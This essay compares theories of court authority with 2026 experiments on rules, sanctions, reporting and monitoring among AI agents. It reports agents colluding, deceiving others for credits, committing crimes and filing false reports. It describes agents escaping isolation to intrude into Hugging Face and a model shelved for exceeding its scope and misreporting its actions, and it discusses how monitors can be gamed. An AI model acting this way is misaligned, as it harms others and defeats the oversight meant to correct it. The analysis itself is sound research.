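Dahl's theory describes Poland quite well. The Tribunal stood in the way of something a new majority badly wanted, and within fourteen months of the election the majority had its own people in charge of the Tribunal. Dahl would have expected this change to take longer and to happen through ordinary retirements. He also thought that a friendly court serves a government mainly by making its policies look legitimate, which is close to the role Sadurski ascribes to the Tribunal after 2016.

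The American evidence is mixed. The Supreme Court granted most of the administration's emergency requests in 2025, as Dahl would expect of a Court with three Trump appointees. But in the tariff case it struck down one of the president's most important economic policies about a year after he began it. No lawmaking majority had voted for those tariffs. Trump had claimed the power to impose them under a law from the 1970s, and the justices were arguably defending Congress against him. Dahl's tables include no similar case because he counted only laws that Congress had passed.

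Vanberg's theory fits the American cases better. Anyone can see whether customs officers are still charging a tariff or soldiers are still on a city street, and importers with expensive lawyers were watching the tariffs. The government obeyed in both cases. It resisted most over people in detention, whom officials could move at night and whose lawyers sometimes could not find them. It also claimed to have complied, based on its reading of one verb. Vanberg would expect this from a government that still feared being caught openly disobeying.

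Vanberg's prediction that judges who foresee evasion will avoid unwelcome rulings held less well. Boasberg, Xinis and Gallagher kept issuing such rulings, as did the twelve Polish judges in March 2016. The Supreme Court's careful wording in the Abrego Garcia case could reflect the caution Vanberg describes or a sincere view about foreign policy. Trial judges may have less freedom to be cautious. The Supreme Court can decline a case, as Hall and Ura found it often does, but Boasberg was randomly assigned his.

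The Polish government's refusal to publish the Tribunal's judgments was highly visible, but Law and Justice still increased its share of the vote from about 38 per cent in 2015 to about 44 per cent in 2019. Its voters knew about the Tribunal and cared more about other things, including a generous new child benefit. When the party lost power in 2023, the courts were one issue among many, alongside inflation and abortion. The abortion dispute had grown out of an October 2020 ruling by the Tribunal, which the party had by then remade. The ruling banned nearly all the abortions that were still legal in Poland, and the government published it after hesitating for three months in the face of huge protests.

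## Experiments of 2026 with rules, reports and sanctions among AI agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries out that action with software tools, such as by sending a message or changing a price. In a shared simulation, several agents act in the same artificial market or town. Software computes the effects of their actions and gives each agent an updated description of its surroundings.

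In 2026 several groups of researchers used such simulations to study what makes agents keep rules. They could run the same society many times, with and without a penalty, which nobody can do with a real government. The weakest arrangement they tried was a written rule in the agents' instructions, with nothing to enforce it. Agents can also face an advisory finding, which its recipients are free to ignore, or a binding finding, which by itself stops, reverses or penalises the action judged. A court order falls between the two, because officials have a legal duty to obey it but it has no effect until somebody carries it out.

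### Collusion in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with enforced penalties in a market of two firms and two products, modelled on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues. A language model ran each firm. Every round it chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as total output rose, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. The models saw the results of earlier rounds and kept notes, but could not message each other.

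Firms in such a market can gain by dividing it between them. In Lin's version, a product's price is 100 minus half the total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete in both products, the cheaper producer of each makes about 47 units and its rival about 27. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can produce for 40, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. The firms can do this without talking, because each can see the other withdrawing.

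The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. One condition had no rule. Another added a written ban on collusion and market division to each model's instructions. In the third, a simple program without a language model watched the public market data for signs of collusion. It issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn relief from their fines.

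The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counted as severe if, for example, production was over 80 per cent more concentrated than it would be between competing firms.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

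The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings, but the program had to use them often. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

At Lin's prices, dividing the market brings a firm an extra 356 a round, while the lowest fine would cost it 630. Collusion becomes unprofitable once the chance of a fine exceeds about 56 per cent at the lowest rate, or 20 per cent at the highest. Vanberg's legislators face the same kind of calculation, but their punishment depends on voters noticing, whereas this program checked the market every round.

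One weakness is that the program checked for concentration and specialisation, the same measures the researchers used to score the results. A model that learned to stay just under the program's thresholds would therefore look competitive in the table. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. Total profits were about 16 per cent lower than in the market without rules, which suggests a real change in behaviour, but the fines account for part of the drop.

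The experiment tests a written rule and a binding finding. It does not test an advisory finding, because whenever a firm learned that the program had caught it colluding, it also faced the threat of a fine.

### A town where complaints had no effect

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 places for 15 days. The agents could use over 120 tools to talk, trade, vote on proposals at the town hall, punch each other, steal and burn down buildings. Their instructions, the town's constitution and the descriptions of the tools all forbade theft, violence, arson and deception.

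In Emergence World, an agent could report a crime at the police station. But *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that a report had no effect and nobody punished any crime. The creators designed the town this way to see whether agents would keep rules without enforcement. Emergence World is therefore a test of a written rule, even though it had a complaints procedure, because nobody judged the complaints and so the other agents had no findings to heed or ignore.

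The researchers ran one town on each of four models and a fifth on a mixture of them.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Verified lies about having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |

Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs, and the agents appeared to have died from running out of energy, which they had to keep replenishing, rather than from crime. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, with very little violence. The population figures therefore measure how well agents looked after themselves at least as much as how well they kept the law.

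The Claude agents always obeyed the rule against violence but broke the rule against deception more often than any other agents. Typically, an agent told its neighbours it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it some, while the town's accounts showed it still had credits.

The other agents in a town also seemed to affect how an agent behaved. Grok agents broke the rules on violence, theft and arson in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Better-behaved neighbours could explain the difference, but so could chance, because Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

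### Recording crimes, punishing them and blocking them

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested what would happen if somebody did enforce the town's rules. The software behind Emergence World was not public, so they built a smaller version with 39 tools and ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each. They chose Grok for all ten agents because it had behaved worst in the original town, though they used a newer model. In the later studies they also made crime profitable so that there would be enough to study.

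Two of the three authors designed the record-keeping protocol that the experiments tested, and all three designed the rule system built on it. They announced their hypotheses before each study and published all the runs, which limits the room for choosing favourable results but does not address bias in the choice of what to test.

The first measure tried was a signed, unalterable record of every action. Agents committed an average of 8.7 crimes per run with the record and 12.3 without it. The difference means little, because there were only three runs of each kind and the counts ranged from 3 to 20 with the record and from 0 to 33 without it. When the software also refused to carry out criminal commands, agents attempted 87 crimes but completed none.

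Next, the researchers compared blocking with punishment. An agent that had suffered or witnessed a crime could report it, and if the software accepted the report as proven, it penalised the offender at once. In one version, the chance that a report was proven matched the rate at which police in New South Wales resolve such crimes, for example 49 per cent for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every accurate report. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement. Anchor was an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict".

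| Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Few agents reported crimes because they had to walk to the police station first. The researchers therefore reran the two punishment arrangements and let agents report from anywhere. Agents then reported about a third of crimes. The record proved 92 per cent of the reports, compared with 42 per cent without it, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154.

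Punishment did not change Anchor's behaviour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in these runs, and the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. The researchers conclude that findings about deterring people should not be assumed to apply to language-model agents.

Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, however. An act of intimidation earned an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about 33 per cent of crimes, so even if every report succeeded, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. They would have had to report more than 38 per cent for the penalty to outweigh the gain. An agent that cared only about its influence would therefore also have kept intimidating others. In the market experiment,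 by contrast, detection was automatic and even the lowest fine could exceed the profit from colluding.

The other nine agents seem to have responded to enforcement. Their crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 and then to 9 as proof became more certain, and from 28 to 11 when agents could report from anywhere. These numbers are small, and the agents' instructions also told them how reliable the proof was, which may have had more effect than the penalties. Anchor was instructed to cause trouble and committed about nine-tenths of the crimes, so the experiment mostly tests whether a penalty can override an agent's instructions. This penalty could not do so with this model.

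Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had also found that preventing an offence worked better than punishing it. They had 18 agents barter goods, and an agent could cheat by accepting a delivery and sending nothing back. The best of the eight arrangements they tried was a mediator that carried out both halves of a trade itself, so traders who used it could not cheat. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that it did better than a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

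None of the 79 runs in the rebuilt town tests an advisory finding, because the signed record contained evidence but no verdict, and every verdict came with a penalty. The researchers could have tested such a finding by announcing that Anchor had committed a crime and leaving its neighbours to decide whether to avoid it, vote it out or do nothing. The closest thing to a direct test is in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026). Wang found that common agent software logged the warnings from its own safety checks and went ahead anyway, and that harmful actions became much rarer once the same warnings stopped the action automatically.

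### A dishonest judge

In the experiments described so far, the software that judged complaints was honest. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. The host blocked crimes, kept the only record and decided every complaint. Anchor belonged to the host organisation.

An honest host prevented all crime. The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete those crimes from the record, and have one of its agents file a false report against a member of another organisation every four hours.

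Over five runs, the dishonest host let 71 crimes through, all of them Anchor's. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 false reports, and each one led to a penalty for an innocent agent. More than half of Anchor's victims belonged to the host's own organisation, whose members also filed 15 of the complaints. Without a judge, the other agents would still have suffered Anchor's crimes, but nobody would have punished them for things they had not done.

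In another version of the experiment, each organisation had its own copy of the record. An agent's action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it, and an accused agent's organisation had no say in whether a report was proven. The same cheating then achieved nothing, as there were no crimes and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

These figures are a limited discovery because the researchers wrote the cheating into the software and say that the outcomes followed from the design. They had only one of the three organisations cheat, so the study does not show what would happen if two cheated together.

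The researchers had not scripted the agents' reactions, and had expected the victims to give up complaining or to strike back. Instead, the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They hardly ever tried to retaliate, and nobody proposed expelling an agent that belonged to the host. However, the agents had only two simulated days to lose faith in their host, and they kept reading in their instructions that a reported crime "is proven from the record".

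### False reports

Agents can also abuse an honest complaints system. Ye and Steinhardt studied this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), using three simulated settings in which agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. An agent could report a rival for breaking the rules. A finding against the rival was binding, since it removed the rival from the competition and ended its earnings.

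Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning that they tended to act in ways their designers did not want. The researchers produced some by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, and others by telling a model to win at all costs. The training included nothing about reporting rivals, and the researchers instructed the trained agents to follow the rules.

In the simplest system, any report removed the agent it named. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the specially trained agents filed many false reports, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of a rival that is emptying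 the lake.

The researchers then tried four improvements. In the first, a small language model checked each report before the system removed an agent. In the second, the system also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The third and fourth kept a reliability score for each agent, with the third treating accurate and false reports equally and the fourth penalising repeated false reports more and more heavily.

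In the equal version, an agent's reliability score is two plus its accurate reports, divided by three plus all its reports, so every agent starts at two-thirds. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two-thirds, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone. An agent that files ten accurate and ten false reports has a score of 12/23, or 0.52, and so keeps most of its influence.

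Escalating penalties close this loophole. If the first false report counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine and so on, ten false reports count as 165, and the same agent's score falls to 12/178, or 0.07. Ten accusers with that record would be needed to trigger one check. American judges did something similar, less formally, when they stopped presuming that the government's lawyers were telling the truth.

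The table gives the results for the specially trained agents. The score measures how much better a system is at removing rule-breakers than at removing the innocent, and random removal would score 1.

| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove agents whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
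| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents for a failed report did worse than chance among the chatbots, because both honest agents and the checking model make mistakes. It did very well in some other tests, in which the misaligned agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system and did so constantly. The score with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of agent, and its lowest result was 1.77. Someone who does not know what kind of cheating to expect would probably choose this score.

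Real populations are unlikely to have equal numbers of good and bad agents. Ye and Steinhardt also point out that a clever agent might try to fool the checking model, a possibility they did not test. Their system depends on agents keeping the same identity between rounds, since an agent that returned under a new name would start again at two-thirds.

### The costs of a veto

Giving a reviewer binding power can also make a group of honest agents worse at its job. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) modelled groups of agents on seven historical governments and gave them 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. In the design based on China's Tang dynasty, one agent drafted a plan, another could send it back for revision, and six more carried it out. The design based on the US federal government had five review stages, and a rejection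 at any of them ended the task. The table gives average scores out of 100 for these two designs, one design without a review stage, and a single agent.

| Design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China, one review | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal, five reviews | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan, no review stage | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

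The Tang design was the best with MiniMax and the worst with Gemini. With Kimi, the reviewing agent sent plans back as many as 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without being approved.

Vetoes do not explain all the poor results. With Gemini, the Tang agents took an average of 5.6 steps per task, slightly fewer than with MiniMax, so they were not stuck in endless revision. Several designs without a review stage also did worse than a single agent. The designs differ in their instructions and number of agents as well as in who can veto what, and Fei and colleagues ran each combination once. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the Tang design scored within about two points of the single agent with every model. There is good evidence that a veto can trap a group in repeated rejection, but the table cannot show how much vetoes hurt performance on average.

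Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, isolated the effect of the veto better by keeping the review the same and changing only when it could overrule the original choice. One agent chose among seven policies. It had to rule out any that broke a limit protecting one member of the group, then pick the one that was best for everyone. A reviewing agent saw the choice and made its own recommendation. Under a broad rule, the recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under a narrow rule, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original broke the limit and the replacement did not.

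In 96 cases the original choice was already the best one. The broad rule replaced it with a worse one in 85 of those cases, and this happened with both models Ali tested. The narrow rule changed none of them, and in this respect it resembles judicial review as Hamilton described it.

Under the narrow rule, a reviewer cannot improve a choice that is permissible but poor. This hardly mattered in the policy task, where the reviewers rarely found the best option anyway. In a second task, choosing public projects within a budget, they were much better at finding it. Reviewers under the broad rule then replaced poor choices with the best one more often than those under the narrow rule did, by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

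Both models were small. The original form had also asked the reviewer for a recommendation every time, which may have encouraged needless changes, so Ali repeated the policy task with an explicit option to keep the original choice. The model Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, but it also kept 19 of the 48 choices that broke the protective limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones.

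## What a checking AI agent without enforcement power could achieve

A checking agent is an AI agent whose task is to judge the actions of other AI agents. Suppose it can read everything those agents do but can only issue advisory findings to them, to their operators (the companies or people who run them) or to the public, all of whom are free to ignore the findings. It cannot stop an action, impose a fine or shut an agent down, so its position is weaker than a court's.

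The experiments of 2026 tested written rules and binding findings but hardly tested a checking agent without enforcement power. Any account of what such an agent could achieve is therefore mostly an inference from the evidence about courts, compared where possible with reports from AI companies and researchers.

### Noticing and acting

If every violation does equal harm, the share of harm a checker stops equals the share of violations it notices times the share of its findings that someone acts on. The figures below are invented.

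| Violations noticed | Findings acted on | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 15% | 13.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |

The checker in the first row detects 900 of 1,000 violations, but somebody acts on only 45 of them. The checker in the last row detects only 600, but somebody acts on 480. Perfect detection would raise the first checker's 45 to only 50, whereas persuading operators to act on 15 per cent of its findings, instead of 5 per cent, would raise it to 135.

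The formula leaves out, among other things, how harmful each violation is and how long operators take to respond. Operators will probably act most readily on the findings that are easiest to address. If the 80 per cent of findings they act on account for only a fifth of the harm noticed, the last figure falls from 48 to 12 per cent. Delay alone would reduce it from 48 to 24 per cent if half the harm had already happened by the time anyone responded.

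Deterrence would increase the checker's effect. Suppose operators who expect embarrassing findings prevent 20 per cent of violations in advance. The first checker then stops that 20 per cent plus 4.5 per cent of the remaining 80, or 23.6 per cent in all. Most of this effect would not appear in its records, just as court records would not show the bills that Hamilton thought legislators would moderate for fear of the courts. But a checker probably deters very little if almost nobody acts on its findings.

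A checker that catches more violations can achieve less if its false alarms lead people to ignore it. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations. A checker that notices 900 of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless actions produces 1,980 false alarms, so only 31 per cent of its findings are correct. An operator who looks into a few dozen findings may well stop reading them. A checker with a higher threshold for flagging, which notices 600 violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions, produces 99 false alarms, and 86 per cent of its findings are correct. It misses 300 more violations, but operators have better reason to act on its findings.

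### Who chooses the checker

Dahl thought the Supreme Court seldom opposed the government for long because presidents kept appointing justices who agreed with them. An operator has far more control over a checking agent than a president has over the Court. It can pick the model, write the instructions and replace the checker at any time, while a president has to wait for a vacancy. If a checker chosen this way never issues an unwelcome finding, the operator's perfect record of compliance is no evidence that the checker constrains it.

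The operator usually pays for the checking as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company can cut its monitoring budget unless a law or contract forbids it.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem for AI than for courts, because a checker may be a copy of the model it judges, whereas a justice who agrees with the president is still a different person. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that agents that look independent may share a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be poor evidence. Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of violations will together miss only 4 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but 20 per cent if they are copies that fail on the same cases.

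Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgment before they see one another's. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) also proposes placing the overseer and the overseen in separate institutions. Both proposals should help with the blind spots, and the second should also help with the budget. They are unlikely to remove the problem, since rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

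### Who carries out the findings

Matthew Hall found that the Supreme Court's rulings usually had their intended effect when lower courts could carry them out directly. An operator can give a checking agent a substitute for lower courts by connecting its findings to software that acts on them directly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of monitoring, safeguards that block actions, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training takes place without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. It also reports that researchers' systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The monitor's finding is binding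 when it triggers the automatic stop. A warning that can lead only to the 35-second stop is still advisory, because somebody has to give the instruction.

With some programming, an AI operator can make its system stop automatically when a checking agent objects. This is probably the agent's largest advantage over a court, because governments cannot easily bind themselves in the same way. No president could have arranged for the deportation planes of March 2025 to turn around automatically when Judge Boasberg ordered it. The operator can also remove the automatic stop, but if it has to log such changes, an outsider could spot the removal more easily than one ignored warning among thousands.

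### When an operator ignores a finding

According to Vanberg's theory, governments obey courts when the public is likely to notice disobedience and would mind it. Disobedience could be easier to notice in AI agents than in officials, because agents act by sending commands to software, so an operator can keep a complete record of what they did.

In the rebuilt Emergence World, a signed record alone made no clear difference to crime. Even a complete record can act as a check only if someone outside the company sees it, understands it and can penalize the company, for example by cancelling a contract or suing. For models that a company uses only internally, there may be no such person.

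Exposure may not affect AI agents the way it affected the American officials Parrillo studied. Törnberg points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which makes reputation a weaker constraint. He would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for what their agents do, and keep records of the agents' actions and the models behind them. If he is right, a finding about an agent should name its operator.

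Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026 that also shows how fast agents can act together. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity tests and intended to keep them isolated. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information about how the tests worked.

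An advisory finding sent to those 700 agents would probably have achieved little, because they had already organised themselves around the violation and had no voters or colleagues whose disapproval could hurt them. The same finding might have achieved much more if it had reached OpenAI's engineers within minutes. A newspaper story a month later could still have embarrassed the company, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

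### Several operators at once

In Weingast's game, a public ruling helps two groups resist a ruler because each learns that the other has heard it. AI companies face a similar coordination problem when they consider slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a meeting that September about a possible voluntary safety pause that would include rival companies, and that agreement might be hard to reach.

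OpenAI later proposed shared rules that would require companies to show their safeguards work before developing AI beyond agreed limits. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not settle what the threshold is or how to pass.

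A checker that all the companies trusted could support such an agreement by establishing who has cheated, as Carrubba thought a court does for trading states. The companies would need to settle the limit first, give the checker access to their systems, and want the agreement to survive. If the checker announces that one company has passed the limit, that company's rivals might punish it, or they might conclude that the agreement is dead and pass the limit too. Competitors also have a motive to file false reports about one another, and the advertising agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation did so.

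### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

People with power sometimes act on findings they could have ignored. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company expected to use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, after its own researchers raised concerns during testing.

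According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its given scope and the other of how it reported its own actions. It also tended to go beyond a request without checking back for further directions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh the unauthorised behaviour against the usefulness of a model that had become more persistent at finishing tasks.

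The test results presumably did not block the release by themselves, since OpenAI presented the outcome as its own decision. If so, the results worked much like advisory findings, and the company accepted them even though that meant giving up a planned product.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. OpenAI had chosen the tests and set the standard, so nobody had to persuade it that the standard was fair. The result was a simple comparison with an earlier model. A product that misreports its own actions is also bad for business. The company was under pressure too, as the Hugging Face intrusion had happened two months earlier, former researchers had issued public warnings, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. One case cannot show which of these mattered. Outsiders also don't know how many worrying results OpenAI has overridden.

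The company responded to the intrusion only after the harm. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. The September decision was better timed because it came before customers had the model. But refusing to release a model does not settle what it may do inside the company, where the July incident began.

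### AgentCity and Törnberg's principles

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) designed a system for agents with different owners that do business with one another. It divides three tasks among separate branches. Agents vote on rules, which are written as smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a shared public ledger. Software carries out the work within those rules, and humans judge disputes. The human adjudicators can see the record of actions and votes but "cannot command either branch".

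This sounds like Hamilton's judiciary, but the adjudicators have much more power. They sit on an Override Panel that can freeze and unfreeze operations, order sanctions against an agent's owner and amend the system's constitution, whereas the Supreme Court cannot amend the American one. Software also automatically freezes any agent whose behaviour departs too far from its normal pattern, so some protection remains if the panel does nothing.

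AgentCity also has a form of judicial review that nobody can disobey. Before a new rule can take effect, software checks its budget, whether agents have the abilities it requires, whether it respects the separation of tasks, and whether its steps fit together. The software blocks any rule that fails. A program can settle these questions, but it would be much harder to automate a ruling on whether a rule treats some agents' owners unfairly, which is closer to what constitutional courts decide.

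The system deters cheating by requiring a deposit. Cheating is unprofitable on average if the gain is less than the expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the deposit and by the share of it that a cheat forfeits. With a deposit of 100, a 60 per cent chance of detection and half the deposit forfeited, the expected loss is 30. If the panel could only give advice and owners paid after 5 per cent of its findings, the expected loss would fall to 1.5, and any cheat that gained more than that would be worth trying.

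Ruan and Zhang realise that a panel with such powers is worth corrupting. Each adjudicator also puts down a deposit, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost between 67 and 80 per cent of a project's total value. On a panel of seven, for example, a briber would need five members and would have to pay each a seventh of the project's value, or 71 per cent in total. They call such bribery irrational, but that is true only if the briber would gain less than the bribes cost. They acknowledge that the design has no remaining defence if the adjudicators are compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

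The published design included no results, only a plan for 40 runs with 200 agents and some small pilot studies. The runs will compare rules in the agents' instructions with rules enforced by contracts. They won't show what an adviser can achieve, because the only arrangement with adjudicators gives them their full powers.

Törnberg proposes seven general principles drawn from research on human institutions. The most relevant here are that authority should be accountable and open to challenge, that institutions should separate tasks with conflicting incentives, that reviewers should be independent, and that humans should set the goals. Reviewers and editors would earn their authority by performing well and could lose it, and an independent body would hear appeals. Törnberg has an interest in the success of these ideas because he runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents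 that applies several of them.

AgentCity makes sure that judgments have consequences, while Törnberg is more concerned that people can correct bad ones. Publishing its reasons and allowing appeals might also help a checker without enforcement power, because operators are more likely to heed a body with a visible record of being right. This is an inference from courts such as Germany's, which took decades to earn its standing.

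Törnberg stresses that principles from human institutions may not work for AI, and he recommends testing them on matched groups of agents under different rules. Researchers could use this method to test advisory findings by running the same agents several times and sending the checker's findings to nobody, to the other agents, to a human operator, or straight to software that stops the action.

### Whether to give the checker power of its own

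The case for giving a checker enforcement power is strongest when agents act faster than people can respond. If every finding stopped the action at once, the first checker above would prevent 90 per cent of the harm instead of 4.5 per cent, but it would also stop 1,980 harmless actions. It makes 2.2 mistakes for every violation it catches, so this is worthwhile only if an average violation does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. The stricter checker makes 99 mistakes and 600 correct findings, so for it the threshold is only about a sixth of the harm of a mistaken stop. An operator might reasonably let the first checker block large payments but not ordinary emails.

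Besides making mistakes, a checker with enforcement power could dishonestly punish innocent agents, as the host did in the simulated town. If the host's findings had only been advisory, the other organisations could have ignored them. Enforcement power also makes a checker a better target for manipulation, and if the checker shares a model with the agents it judges, a trick that fools them may fool it too. Companies might give a checker more access if they know it cannot shut them down, though nobody seems to have tested this.

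A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. Ruan proposes independent verification before an agent does anything irreversible. A checker could pause such an action until a person had reviewed it, without having the power to punish anyone or choose a different action. If a mistaken pause is a tenth as harmful as a mistaken cancellation, the first checker's threshold falls from 2.2 to 0.22.

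However, holds take up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, the first checker's 2,880 findings would take 240 hours to review, and the stricter checker's 699 would take about 58. An operator with only 58 hours might review findings in random order and let the unreviewed actions go ahead. If the reviewers always decided correctly, they would stop about 218 violations with the first checker and 600 with the stricter one.
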